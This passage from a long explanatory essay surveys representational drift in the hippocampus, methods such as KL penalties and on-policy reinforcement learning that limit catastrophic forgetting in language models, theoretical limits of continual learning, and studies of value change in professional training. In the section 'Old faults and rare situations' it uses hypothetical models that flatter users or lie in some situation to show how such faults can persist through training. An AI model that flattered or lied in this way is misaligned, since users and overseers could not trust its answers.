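Haimerl and Machens also predict that a decoder trained on many days should work across all of them, even though one trained on a single day fails later. Schoonover and colleagues found that combining several days of recordings did not improve their decoder. This counts against the theory but does not refute it, because Schoonover and colleagues had only a few test days, and Haimerl and Machens warn that such a decoder may be hard to find. A better test may be to measure how far each cell's preferences move. They should stay within limits if synapses are fixed, whereas in a simulation with changing synapses they eventually drifted without limit.

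Drift could also come from storing new memories in the same cells. Driscoll and colleagues tested this by teaching two of their mice new wall patterns. Cells that had recently responded to the old patterns were especially likely to respond to the new ones. Learning slightly increased changes within a session, but the cells did not drift detectably faster from day to day. Everyday experience outside the maze could still have contributed to drift. Drift might also help memory. *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory* proposes that gradual changes in the active cells record when something happened, which could help an animal tell apart two events in the same place.

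Finally, some drift may reflect small, unmeasured changes in behavior. Liberti, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *A stable hippocampal code in freely flying bats*, recorded hippocampal cells in seven fruit bats, which repeat their flight paths precisely. Most cells kept responding at the same points along a path for days and weeks. Their responses became slightly less similar over time, but so did the flights, and simulated cells with fixed responses showed a similar decline. Two of the bats mostly switched to different paths when the lights were off, which made their cells seem to respond to different places. On the paths these bats flew in both light and dark, the cells' responses were stable.

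Liberti and colleagues suggest that mice might also show stable responses in more controlled tasks, although mice may have a less stable hippocampus. Changes in behavior seem unlikely to explain all the drift elsewhere. Driscoll and colleagues took running, position and reward into account, and found that cell activity changed far more over weeks than it differed between the trials with the most and least similar behavior. Schoonover and colleagues found drift even in mice that only had to smell odors while their heads were held still.

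Researchers may also mistake one cell for another between sessions, which would look like drift. In *Stars2Cells*, Peden-Asarch, Honan and colleagues (2026) tested a common method for matching cells on simulated recordings whose images had shifted, rotated or lost cells. It scored 36 percent on a combined measure of correct and missed matches, while their own method scored 98 percent. With the new method, they still found almost complete turnover among the cells that responded when rats pressed a lever for fentanyl. In Schoonover and colleagues' data, the same cells' responses drifted at different rates for familiar and unfamiliar smells within a single session, which matching errors could not easily produce.

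### Drift toward sturdier memories

If synapses drift among equivalent arrangements, they may reach better ones than learning produced. Natrajan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *Stability through plasticity*, studied this in a model whose cells stay silent when their total input is below zero and reach a maximum output when it is high. A small change in input changes a cell's output only between these limits.

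Suppose two such cells, each with a maximum output of 5, must together produce 4. After learning, each might have an input of 2. If new learning raises both inputs by 1, the total becomes 6, an error of 2. But the cells could also produce 4 with inputs of 4 and −3. The same change then makes the total 5, an error of only 1, because the second cell stays silent.

Random drift favors these sturdier arrangements because there are more of them. When both cells are active, their inputs must add up to exactly 4, but a silent cell's input can be any negative number. If inputs can go as low as −20, a pair of cells that wanders evenly among the solutions spends about 88 percent of its time with one cell silent. That share depends on the range of inputs, and falls to about 26 percent if they can go no lower than −1.

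In the full simulations, drift between lessons reduced the damage that new learning did to old memories. It also made learning harder, for the same reason that inactive units stopped learning in Dohare and colleagues' networks. Natrajan and Fitzgerald therefore added an "allocation" step before each new lesson, which moves the cells' inputs for that lesson back into the responsive range without changing their inputs for old lessons. With this step, the network could store as many memories as it had input cells.

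The paper says it is unclear how a brain could do this, since its method uses information about every input the network will store. The simulations also restrict the weights to working solutions as they drift. They show what drift could achieve if something keeps behavior stable, but not what that something is.

### Drift and rarely used values

A person's honesty need not depend on the same synapses from year to year. But the two-weight learner suggests that drift is harmless only where use or feedback keeps behavior correct. Suppose task A stands for telling customers the right price, which a saleswoman does every day and would soon hear about if she got it wrong. The input (1, 0) stands for a rare situation in which only she knows that a product is dangerous. Her prices could stay correct for 1,000 days while her response to the dangerous product drifted by about 0.22, and nobody would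 notice until the situation arose.

Practice in similar situations would reduce this drift. If the rare case were (1, 0.8), much closer to A's (1, 1), the answer would typically drift by only about 0.05 over the same period. Someone who is often honest when honesty puts them at a slight disadvantage may therefore be better able to resist a large temptation than someone whose honesty is only tested on prices.

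The animal evidence does not settle how much practice a value needs. Smell responses drifted faster once daily exposure stopped, but the bats' cells stayed stable even for paths the animals had not flown for several days. A person may go years without a serious temptation, far longer than any of these experiments lasted.

Natrajan and Fitzgerald's model also suggests a drawback to a very stable value. If two cells must produce 5 and their inputs have drifted to 8 and −3, small changes to either input have no effect. A value stored this way would persist through much unrelated learning, but small corrections would not change it if it were mistaken.

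## Holding behavior near its old form while learning

A brain can keep producing the same behavior while the cells and synapses behind it change. Engineers can try to do the same in artificial networks by letting the weights change freely and penalizing changes in the network's outputs. Because they can't check every possible input, they have to choose which ones to use when comparing old outputs with new ones.

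### Learning without Forgetting

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, used this approach to add new tasks to image classifiers without the old training pictures. Before training, they ran each new-task picture through the old network and recorded the probability it gave to every old label. They added output units for the new task and trained those first, with the rest of the network frozen. Then they trained all the weights together to give the right new labels while reproducing the recorded probabilities. Training a network to imitate another's outputs is called distillation, and here the network imitated its own earlier version.

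The method worked best when the new pictures resembled the old ones. A network trained on ImageNet lost 0.8 percentage points of its accuracy there after learning a similar set of photographs, compared with 1.7 after ordinary fine-tuning. After learning handwritten digits, it lost 7.3 points, compared with 10.1 with fine-tuning. A network's answers on pictures of digits contain little information about how it classifies photographs, so preserving those answers did little to protect that ability.

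Li and Hoiem also tried penalizing changes to the weights, with the same penalty on every weight. Keeping the outputs close to their old values worked better, probably because many small changes in weights can add up to a large change in an output.

### Which answers to hold

Suppose the two-weight learner has finished task A at (0.5, 0.5), where its answer to A's input is 1. We then train it on B and penalize any change in that answer. For a linear learner, this is the same penalty as EWC with the full matrix, so training leads to (0, 1) again, which solves both tasks. This method needs only A's input and the learner's old answer to it, so we don't have to calculate a matrix.

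If we have only B's input, we can hold the learner near its old answer only on that input, where the answer was 0.5. The learner now minimizes ½w1² + (λ/2)(w1 − 0.5)², where the first term is the error on B and the second is the penalty. Neither term depends on w2, so w2 stays at 0.5. The results are the same as with diagonal EWC, and the penalty protects A only by making the learner learn less of B.

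Li and Hoiem partly avoided this conflict by giving each task its own output units, so a network could keep its old answer about a picture while learning a new one. A language model uses the same output units for every task, so old and new answers to the same prompt compete directly.

### The KL penalty

A language model gives each possible answer a probability. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities, p, is from another, q:

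KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) × ln(p(y) / q(y)), summed over all answers y

Suppose a model answers a question with X 80 percent of the time and Y 20 percent, and training changes this to 50 percent each. The KL divergence from old to new is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. From new to old, it is 0.22. If nothing had changed, both would be zero.

In reinforcement learning, engineers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward, so that training maximizes:

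average reward − β × KL(new ‖ old)

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, give the best solution:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z scales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. If Y earns a reward of 1 and X earns nothing, Y's probability rises from 20 percent to 40 percent when β is 1, to 65 percent when β is 0.5, and to above 99.9 percent when β is 0.1. A weak penalty therefore hardly limits how far the reward can change behavior. It mainly discourages changes that earn no extra reward, because two answers with the same reward keep their old ratio of probabilities.

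Common methods measure the penalty only on prompts from the new task, which is like holding the two-weight learner's answer to B fixed, but forgetting depends on how the model's answers to old prompts change. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that if a model had fully learned an old task, its cross-entropy on that task (the usual measure of error for language models) rises by the average KL divergence between its old and new predictions on the task's inputs.

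### *RL's Razor*

It is therefore surprising that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that KL divergence on the new task alone might predict forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion weights, on math problems, chemistry questions or using software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can in a simulation. In each case they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success. They used no KL penalty, so nothing explicitly held the models near their old answers.

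The researchers trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. They tested the language models' old abilities on six benchmarks, including general knowledge, coding and following instructions. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores only by losing old abilities, most steeply in math.

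To look for the cause, they used a small network that had learned to classify both digits and clothing. For digits, any label with the right parity counted as correct, so the network could call a 4 an 8. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL divergence from old to new answers on the digits explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58 percent. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 percent.

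The most convincing test used ideal labels, which were the always-correct labels closest to the old network's answers for each digit. If the old network called an even digit 4 with probability 0.3 and 8 with probability 0.1, and otherwise gave an odd label, the ideal labels would be 4 three quarters of the time and 8 one quarter of the time. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the answers the network learned evidently mattered more than the algorithm. But this test was possible only because the task was so simple, and nobody can calculate ideal labels for open-ended text.

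The two-weight learner shows that the relationship can't hold everywhere. Every solution to task B outputs 0 on B's input, so all are equally far from the old answer there. Yet the solution (0, 0.5) halves the answer on A, while (0, 1) preserves it. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why larger shifts on a new task disrupt old abilities.

### Why a learner's own attempts lead to a nearby solution

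In on-policy training, a model learns from its own current attempts. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly half the time, correctly and briefly 40 percent of the time, and correctly at length 10 percent of the time. If it trains only on its correct answers, it moves toward 80 percent brief answers and 20 percent long ones, which keeps the original four-to-one ratio. The KL divergence from the new distribution to the old one is ln 2, or about 0.69, and no other mix of only correct answers has a lower divergence.

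Now suppose a supervised data set contains only long answers. The model moves toward always giving long answers, at a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.30. Both versions are always right, but this one has also learned a preference for length that the task did not require. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple classifier that fitting such preferences can disrupt earlier predictions even when every example is correct.

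Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated training on rewarded attempts leads to the nearest solution, but under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. They also checked whether the benefit came instead from the way reinforcement learning pushes the model away from failed attempts. On the chemistry questions, a version that ignored failures retained old abilities about as well as one that used them. A method that learned from other models' right and wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

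### Fresh data or small changes?

Chen and colleagues also credit on-policy data but are less convinced that KL divergence explains its effect. They trained four models, with 1 to 8 billion weights each, on following instructions, general knowledge or an arithmetic game. The table gives results in percentage points for Llama 3.1, the 8-billion-weight model. "Loss" is the average drop on other tasks, including refusing harmful requests, and a negative loss is an improvement.

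| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. How recently the model had written its training answers mattered more. Models trained on correct answers they had written before training began still forgot a lot. When the model wrote new answers before each pass through the data, supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting.

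KL divergence alone would be a poor indicator of how much a model had forgotten. Across two smaller models, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27 percent of the variation. One model lost 14 points at a KL divergence of 3.0 after learning one new task, but only 6.2 points at 47.8 after learning another. Because the tasks differed and the researchers estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, the relationship could be stronger within a single task.

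On-policy learning has limits too. Chen and colleagues simulated a learner whose answers formed two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. The equivalent of reinforcement learning could move the new curve into place while leaving the old one almost intact, but it damaged the old curve when the new target was far enough away. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a matching proof that this kind of training puts very little pressure on old answers that are already right, if old and new answers are well separated.

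### Replications and counterexamples from 2026

Several later experiments support the advantage of on-policy learning. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot models forgot little when they learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, but forgot catastrophically when they were trained by supervised fine-tuning instead. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), replaying the model's own outputs worked better than replaying the original answers.

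Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) present the clearest challenge in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They repeated experiments from *Retaining by Doing* and from another paper that Shenfeld co-wrote, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), but with lower learning rates and smaller batches. On a tool-use task, these changes reduced supervised fine-tuning's gain in the new skill by about 1 point and its loss of old ability by 9.3 points. They also repeated Chen and colleagues' worst case, Llama learning general knowledge, and found settings under which supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning's gain with essentially no forgetting.

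Joshi and colleagues then compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which the model writes its own answer and learns to match the next-word probabilities of a copy that can see a worked example. With settings chosen for both gain and retention, the two methods did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. On bar exam questions, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of settings. On-policy data therefore seems helpful but not always necessary, and much of the forgetting in the experiments they repeated came from aggressive training.

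Reinforcement learning can also cause severe forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle both text and images on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation and reading financial charts. In a 4-billion-weight model, the best standard reinforcement learning method averaged 70 percent accuracy when each task was tested just after training on it, but 56 percent when all five were tested at the end. Supervised fine-tuning fell from 63 to 40 percent. Adding the usual KL penalty to one reinforcement learning method slowed learning in all three model sizes without consistently improving final accuracy.

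Luo and colleagues argue that the penalty should apply to old tasks' inputs. Because engineers may no longer have those inputs, the researchers instead restrained the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks, a method similar to EWC that takes less compute. This raised the 4-billion-weight model's final average to 67 percent, while restraining the same number of randomly chosen weights left it at 56 percent.

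Results are also mixed when engineers add a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), training on invented news lowered a 3-billion-weight model's math score from 37 to 24 percent without the penalty, but only to 36 percent with it. A 7-billion-weight model's score fell from 50 to 24 percent without the penalty and to 28 percent with it. In the same experiments, correlations between KL divergence and forgetting ranged from +0.54 to −0.55, though each came from only six runs.

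### Old faults and rare situations

A method that keeps a model's behavior steady also preserves its faults. Suppose a third of a model's correct answers include needless flattery. If the reward checks only correctness, a third of the correct answers will still include flattery at the optimum under a KL penalty. If the trainers also give plain answers one more point of reward than flattering ones, the share falls only to 16 percent when β, the penalty's weight, is 1. A lower β would correct the fault faster, but it would also protect good habits less.

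A model that learns only from its own attempts can't learn an answer it never gives. If it always lies in some situation, there are no honest attempts to reward. Somebody would have to supply an honest example, which is off-policy data.

For a firmly held value, holding outputs has an advantage over EWC, because EWC penalizes weight changes only weakly when a model is confident. Suppose a model is honest 99 percent of the time in some situation, and one weight sets the log-odds of honesty. If training lowers honesty to 50 percent, EWC's penalty at λ = 1 is about 0.10, while the KL divergence from old to new is 0.64. If honesty falls to 1 percent, the penalty is 0.42 and the divergence is 4.5.

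But averaging over prompts can erase this advantage. If that situation makes up one prompt in 10,000, a fall in honesty from 99 to 1 percent adds only 0.00045 to the average KL divergence. Changing an evenly split answer from 50 to 51.5 percent on every prompt would add about as much. Averages can also hide lost skills. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks success on individual test questions during reinforcement learning and finds that the model loses the ability to answer some of them and doesn't regain it.

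Engineers could measure KL divergence separately on situations that test honesty. They would first have to collect those situations, since a skill's training prompts may include none of them. As with memory-aware synapses, this approach would protect whatever the model already does in those situations, honest or not.

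## Can any learner escape the dilemma? The theoretical limits

Grossberg and Sutton think that catastrophic forgetting can be cured, while engineers who use EWC or a KL penalty accept a compromise. Theorists have asked whether any learner could do better. Their answers depend on what the tasks demand, how much the learner can store and whether old tasks come back.

### Three kinds of conflict

Tasks A and B are compatible because the weights (0, 1) solve both. Several of the methods above can find these weights, so forgetting is avoidable.

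Once the two-weight learner has solved both tasks, its weights are fully determined. Any input (x1, x2) equals x2 times A's input plus (x1 − x2) times B's, so the learner's answer must be x2. A third task that maps (1, 2) to 2 happens to require no change to the weights. If it maps (1, 2) to 3, the learner can fit it only by changing its answer to A or B. More capacity can help. Suppose the learner gains a third input, which is 0 in the old tasks and 1 in the new one. Setting that input's weight to 1 gives the answer 3 without changing the old answers.

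Contradictory demands are worse. If the input (1, 1) must give both 1 and 0, extra weights do not help unless a label distinguishes the two contexts.

### Learning as narrowing down

Compatible tasks could still be hard to learn in sequence if finding the shared solution takes too much memory or computation. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, argue that in general it does. They set a criterion for doing a task well enough, such as an error of at most 0.1, which gives each task a set of acceptable weights. For A, the set is the strip where w1 + w2 lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and for B, the strip where w1 lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A learner that forgets nothing must finish each task with weights in the overlap of all the sets so far. It carries forward only its current weights and whatever extra information it has stored. They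 call a learner optimal if its weights stay in the overlap for every permitted sequence of tasks.

Such a learner needs what they call perfect memory. If it finishes task A at (0.5, 0.5) and remembers only that point, it cannot tell when B arrives that (0, 1) would preserve A and (0, 0.5) would not. Another task might have required w1 to be 1, or 7, and the learner has to be ready for all of these. So among the settings that solve all past tasks, it must be able to reconstruct at least one from each group that future tasks could tell apart. It does not necessarily have to store every example. With exact answers, the solutions to A form a line, which takes only a few numbers to describe. The theorem also assumes that for any setting of the weights, some sequence of tasks could single it out. If only a few kinds of task can arrive, the learner can discard more.

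The second result is that optimal continual learning is NP-hard if the sets can be arbitrary polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A learner that can always find a point in the overlap can also determine whether there is any overlap, so optimal learning is at least as hard as answering that question. Knoblauch and colleagues cite proofs that the question is NP-complete for arbitrary polytopes. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

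Their own example, a linear model with an error limit, does not look hard. Each training example adds two inequalities, and a learner that keeps them all can find suitable weights by linear programming in polynomial time. Any difficulty must come from how the learner stores the sets, or from more complicated sets such as those of deep networks. Even for these sets, the theorem is about the worst case. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022) observe in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* that theory once predicted that ordinary learning would be intractable too, and that deep networks have contradicted those predictions.

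Knoblauch and colleagues think the need for perfect memory explains why replay tends to beat penalties like EWC's. Stored examples approximate the old sets, while a penalty assumes those sets have a particular shape. This fits diagonal EWC's failure on task A. But the theorem is about what a flawless learner needs, so it does not prove that more memory always helps other learners. A learner also has to use what it stores. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) finds forgetting even when the whole history stays in a model's input and no weights change, because the model gives earlier tasks less attention.

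### When perfect memory is cheap

*The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) avoids the NP-hardness by assuming that at least one setting of the weights solves all the tasks. Its ideal learner looks for a solution to each new task only among the settings that solve all the earlier ones, so it never forgets.

In a linear model, the learner stores one solution and the directions in which the weights can still move. After task A, these are (0.5, 0.5) and (1, −1), so every remaining candidate has the form (0.5 + a, 0.5 − a). Task B requires the first weight to be 0, so a is −0.5 and the learner moves to (0, 1). Storage never grows, because each task can only remove directions. In a deep network, the learner would have to work out the complete set of solutions to each task, which Peng and colleagues say is beyond current research.

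The memory a learner needs can stay bounded even when tasks conflict. *PMF-CL* (2026) presents a method whose memory use grows with the square of the number of weights but not with the number of tasks. In linear regression, the method reaches the same weights as training on all the tasks together.

The two-weight learner shows why this is possible. The best weights for any collection of tasks, even a million of them, depend only on five running totals: the sums of x1², x1·x2, x2², x1·y and x2·y, where y is the correct answer. After task A and the task that maps (1, 1) to 0, the totals are 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the best answer to (1, 1) is 0.5.

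A linear model with a billion weights would need to store about 500 quadrillion numbers, so a bounded memory requirement can still be impractical. The exact result also depends on the type of problem. According to *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023), penalties based on Fisher information, as in EWC, can prevent forgetting in linear regression but not in linear classification.

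### Memory that grows with every task

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng asked how much memory a learner needs to learn k tasks if it sees each one only once. The tasks are yes-or-no classifications, and a single rule answers all of them correctly, so they are compatible. The learner can draw as many examples as it likes from a task but cannot return to it later. At the end, with 99 percent probability, its error rate must be at most ε on every task.

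They prove that for some families of rules, the memory in bits must grow at least in proportion to:

k × d × b / ε

Here b is the number of bits needed to store one example, and d is the family's VC dimension, a measure of its complexity. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the family's rules can label in every possible way. Ten times as many tasks require ten times as much memory, so the learner saves no memory compared with keeping a separate model for each task.

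The proof divides the learner's work among three people. Alice sees all the tasks except the last, and each of them marks a few scattered spots in a region "yes". Bob sees the last task, which marks many of the other spots in one of Alice's regions "no". Charlie must then say whether a given spot is a yes or a no. Alice can send only one set of notes to Bob, who sends one set to Charlie. She doesn't know which region Bob will see, so she has to describe them all. If her notes are too short, Bob can compensate only by sending Charlie a huge amount of detail about his own task.

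Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng built this family of rules to be difficult, and the bound does not hold for every family. Linear regression, for example, avoids it by keeping running totals. Amit and Fusi's limit on synapses also assumes that memories are unrelated. Real tasks usually have more in common. Scialom and colleagues found that a language model can often keep its old skills with only a little replay, partly because the new material draws on the same grammar and knowledge. Still, the bound rules out a general method that remembers any sequence of compatible tasks in a fixed amount of memory. ART's stability theorems are consistent with this, since an ART network may have to keep adding categories.

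Repetition greatly reduces the requirement. If the learner can go through the whole sequence c times, it needs only about this much memory, leaving out factors that grow slowly:

(k / ε)^(2/c) × d × b

With 100 tasks and an error limit of 1 percent, k/ε is 10,000, so the lower bound for a single pass is proportional to 10,000 × d × b. Four passes reduce the requirement to about 100 × d × b, and eight passes to about 10 × d × b. The method trains several rules, giving more weight to the examples that earlier rules got wrong, and takes a majority vote. The vote is essential because a learner that must end with a single rule from the original family gains far less from extra passes.

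Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng see this as support for replay. They admit that a learner lives only once, but point out that robots and self-driving cars often revisit similar surroundings.

### Forgetting that fades with repetition

Linear models benefit from repetition even if they store only their weights. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* shows that the angle between two tasks determines how fast they stop interfering. For tasks with one input each, every switch multiplies the distance to the joint solution by the cosine of the angle between the inputs. The inputs to A and B are 45 degrees apart, so each switch multiplies the distance by 0.71.

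After one pass through two compatible tasks, the worst possible forgetting is proportional to cos²θ × sin²θ, where θ is the angle between their inputs. It is zero when the inputs point in the same direction or are at right angles, and highest at 45 degrees, which is the angle between A and B. After many rounds, very similar tasks cause the most forgetting, because each switch between them moves the weights so little.

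Without repetition, small steps can add up to nearly complete forgetting. Suppose the two-weight learner begins at (0, 0), where it already solves task B. It then gets 90 lessons, whose inputs all have length 1. Each input is turned one degree further from B's input, (1, 0), so the last is (0, 1). The weights (0, 1) solve every lesson. Each lesson changes the learner's answer to the previous lesson by only about 0.017, but by the end the weights are (0.99, 1), and the learner answers 0.99 on B instead of 0. If it had gone straight from B to the last lesson, its weights would be (0, 1) and it would still answer 0 on B.

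If tasks recur in a fixed cycle or a random order, forgetting in these models shrinks toward zero. For random orders, *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) established the first rate that does not depend on the number of weights, but halving the bound on forgetting took 16 times as many lessons. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) reduced this to twice as many, the best possible rate. Gemini suggested the key idea in an incomplete argument, and ChatGPT found a proof. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* extends almost the same rate to a broad class of problems whose error curves are smooth and bowl-shaped.

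*Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) shows that a single pass through tasks in a greedy order based on how similar they are can fail catastrophically.

### When repetition is not enough

Deep networks do not have this guarantee. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with four weights and two compatible tasks. The model takes two numbers as input and multiplies each by the difference between two squared weights. One task's input is close to (1/9, 1) and the other's is close to (1/9, −1), and the output for each must be at least 1. Multiplying the first number by a little over 9 and the second by about 0 would solve both tasks.

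But a learner that starts at zero can solve either task with a smaller change by using the second input. One task pushes the second input's multiplier up and the other pushes it down, so the learner keeps reversing itself and never begins to use the first input, however often the tasks alternate. A linear learner would eventually find the solution that works for both tasks.

The same work proves that repeated training does converge if it starts close enough to a joint solution and the network is sufficiently smooth. Schliserman and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models may often start that close, because they already do fairly well on many new tasks. This is plausible and may help explain why fine-tuning sometimes causes little forgetting, but it would be hard to check how close a given language model is to a joint solution.

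Peng and Risteski (2022), in *Continual learning*, identify another obstacle in a setting where tasks share a set of features and each task has its own readout that turns those features into an answer. Later training can change the features but not the old readouts. When the features are linear, their algorithm protects old tasks by changing the features only in directions that those tasks don't use. For nonlinear features, they construct tasks on which no algorithm has even a 50% chance of getting every error below 0.001. Unlimited computing power would not help, because the learner has to commit to a readout before it knows what features later tasks will need.

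This theorem would not apply if the learner updated its old readouts, but that requires old data. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with language models, retraining the output layer recovered much of the lost performance, which suggests that updating the readouts could be worthwhile.

### A limit on plasticity and control

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, prove a trade-off that sounds like the stability–plasticity dilemma but is not the same. They define plasticity as the influence of an agent's observations on its actions, and empowerment as the influence of its actions on what it observes. They measure both by directed information:

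I(X → Y) = Σ I(X₁…Xᵢ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁), summed over steps i

Each term is the number of bits that the X sequence so far reveals about the next Y, beyond what earlier Ys already reveal. For plasticity, X is the observations and Y is the actions. For empowerment, they swap places. Over the same stretch of time:

plasticity + empowerment ≤ m

The limit m is the most information that the actions or the observations could carry, whichever is smaller. If each action and each observation has two possible values, m is about one bit per step. The limit follows from a conservation law. The information that the actions and observations share equals the sum of the influences in each direction, and it cannot exceed what either sequence can hold.

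Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the first room, the lever does nothing and the light switches at random, so the mouse can react to the light but not control it. In the last room, the lever controls the light completely. Plasticity can be highest in the first room and empowerment in the last.

None of this limits stability. A mouse that pulls the lever at random in the last room has high empowerment but may remember nothing. A machine that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable, but it has no empowerment if its answers affect nothing. A thermostat has some plasticity in this sense because it reacts to the temperature, so plasticity does not require lasting learning. Abel and colleagues think their approach could lead to a definition of stability, but leave that to future work.

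### Protecting values without remembering everything

Most of these theorems require a learner to retain every task it has learned. *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) reports the view that forgetting information that never comes up again is not "catastrophic". That seems right for many skills. A surgeon can safely forget how to operate a machine that hospitals no longer use, as long as learning its replacement does not make them less honest.

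Protecting a fixed set of commitments can therefore take much less storage. Suppose a linear learner with 1,000 weights has ten commitments, each a particular input with its correct answer. It can store the ten inputs, which takes 10,000 numbers, and change its weights only in directions that don't affect those answers. It can then learn and forget any number of skills without more storage for its commitments. The two-weight learner can do the same by protecting only task A. It learns B by moving to (0, 1). If a later task maps (1, 0) to 1, it moves to (1, 0) and forgets B, but its answer on A stays 1.

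A few commitments can also cover many situations. Fixing the answers to the ten inputs also fixes the answer to every input that is a combination of them. If the same few features determined what honesty requires everywhere, a learner could protect its honesty in any number of new situations without giving up any more of its capacity to learn.

This advantage disappears when new situations bring new features. A lawyer may have firm views about lying to clients and still have to work out what to tell the other side in a negotiation. If the old commitments do not settle the answer, the lawyer needs a new commitment. If such cases keep arising, the number of commitments grows with the number of tasks. A linear learner with 1,000 weights can hold at most 1,000 independent commitments, at which point all its answers are fixed and it cannot learn anything new. Like Alice, it also cannot predict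 which past lessons a future case will depend on.

During the 90 small lessons, comparing the learner with its state one lesson earlier would reveal almost nothing, while retesting it on B would reveal the drift long before the end. An employer or an AI company that checks for changes in values should therefore compare current behavior with the original commitments as well as with the previous version.

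Some commitments also conflict. A doctor may have promised both to keep a patient's secret and to be open with the patient's family. More memory would not resolve this, and somebody has to decide which promise to break. The ideal continual learner cannot make that decision, because it never brings back a solution that an earlier lesson ruled out.

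## Does learning a profession change people's values?

Theorems about what a learner could protect don't show which values people keep in practice. Professional training is a good place to study this because trainees spend years acquiring difficult skills among people who already hold the profession's values. Since the 1950s, researchers have looked for changes in the values of doctors, lawyers, economists, police officers and soldiers. They have found less change than the reputation of medical or law school would suggest, and much of the evidence comes from people's ratings of themselves.

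### Setting idealism aside

In *The Student-Physician* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton and colleagues treated medical school as a case of socialization, the process by which people take on the values, attitudes and skills of a group they want to join. In their account, students gradually come to think like physicians by learning from teachers, patients and one another.

Howard Becker and Blanche Geer described a less steady process. In *How I Learned What a Crock Was* (1993), Becker recalls arriving at the University of Kansas Medical School in 1955 with little plan beyond "hanging around with the students". The students called patients with many complaints but no detectable disease "crocks". The students disliked these patients partly because they could learn little from them.

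In "The Fate of Idealism in Medical School" (1958), Becker and Geer reported that students arrived wanting to help people but found more to learn than they could manage, so they concentrated on what their teachers would test. Later, they saw patients largely as chances to learn. The students sounded cynical, but Becker and Geer thought they had only set their idealism aside while school made other demands. Their idealism returned near graduation, when they began planning their careers, but in a more specific form, such as concern about which kinds of practice would let them treat patients well.

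This looks like the savings that psychologists find in networks, where something apparently lost comes back quickly. But Becker and Geer relied on observation and conversation, so they could not measure whether the idealism that returned was as strong as before.

### Selection or socialization?

Suppose police officers value obedience more than other people do. Training may have taught them this (socialization), or the job may have attracted people who already valued obedience (selection). Recruits who don't fit may also leave, so the group's average values can change even if no individual's do.

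To separate these explanations, researchers need to measure trainees' values before and after training and compare them with similar people who didn't train, because young adults' values change anyway. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues followed 270 people in their twenties for eight years (*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*). On average, power became more important to them and achievement less important. If trainees' concern for power rises by 0.5 points and the comparison group's rises by 0.3, the training probably accounts for only 0.2 points.

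Even then, the two groups might have changed differently without the training. Random assignment largely solves this problem, but few professions choose their trainees by lottery.

### Police recruits, students and migrants

*Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, 2014) compared selection with socialization in three groups. The police recruits and students rated values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The researchers subtracted each person's average rating from each of their ratings, so the scores measure how important a value is to a person relative to their other values.

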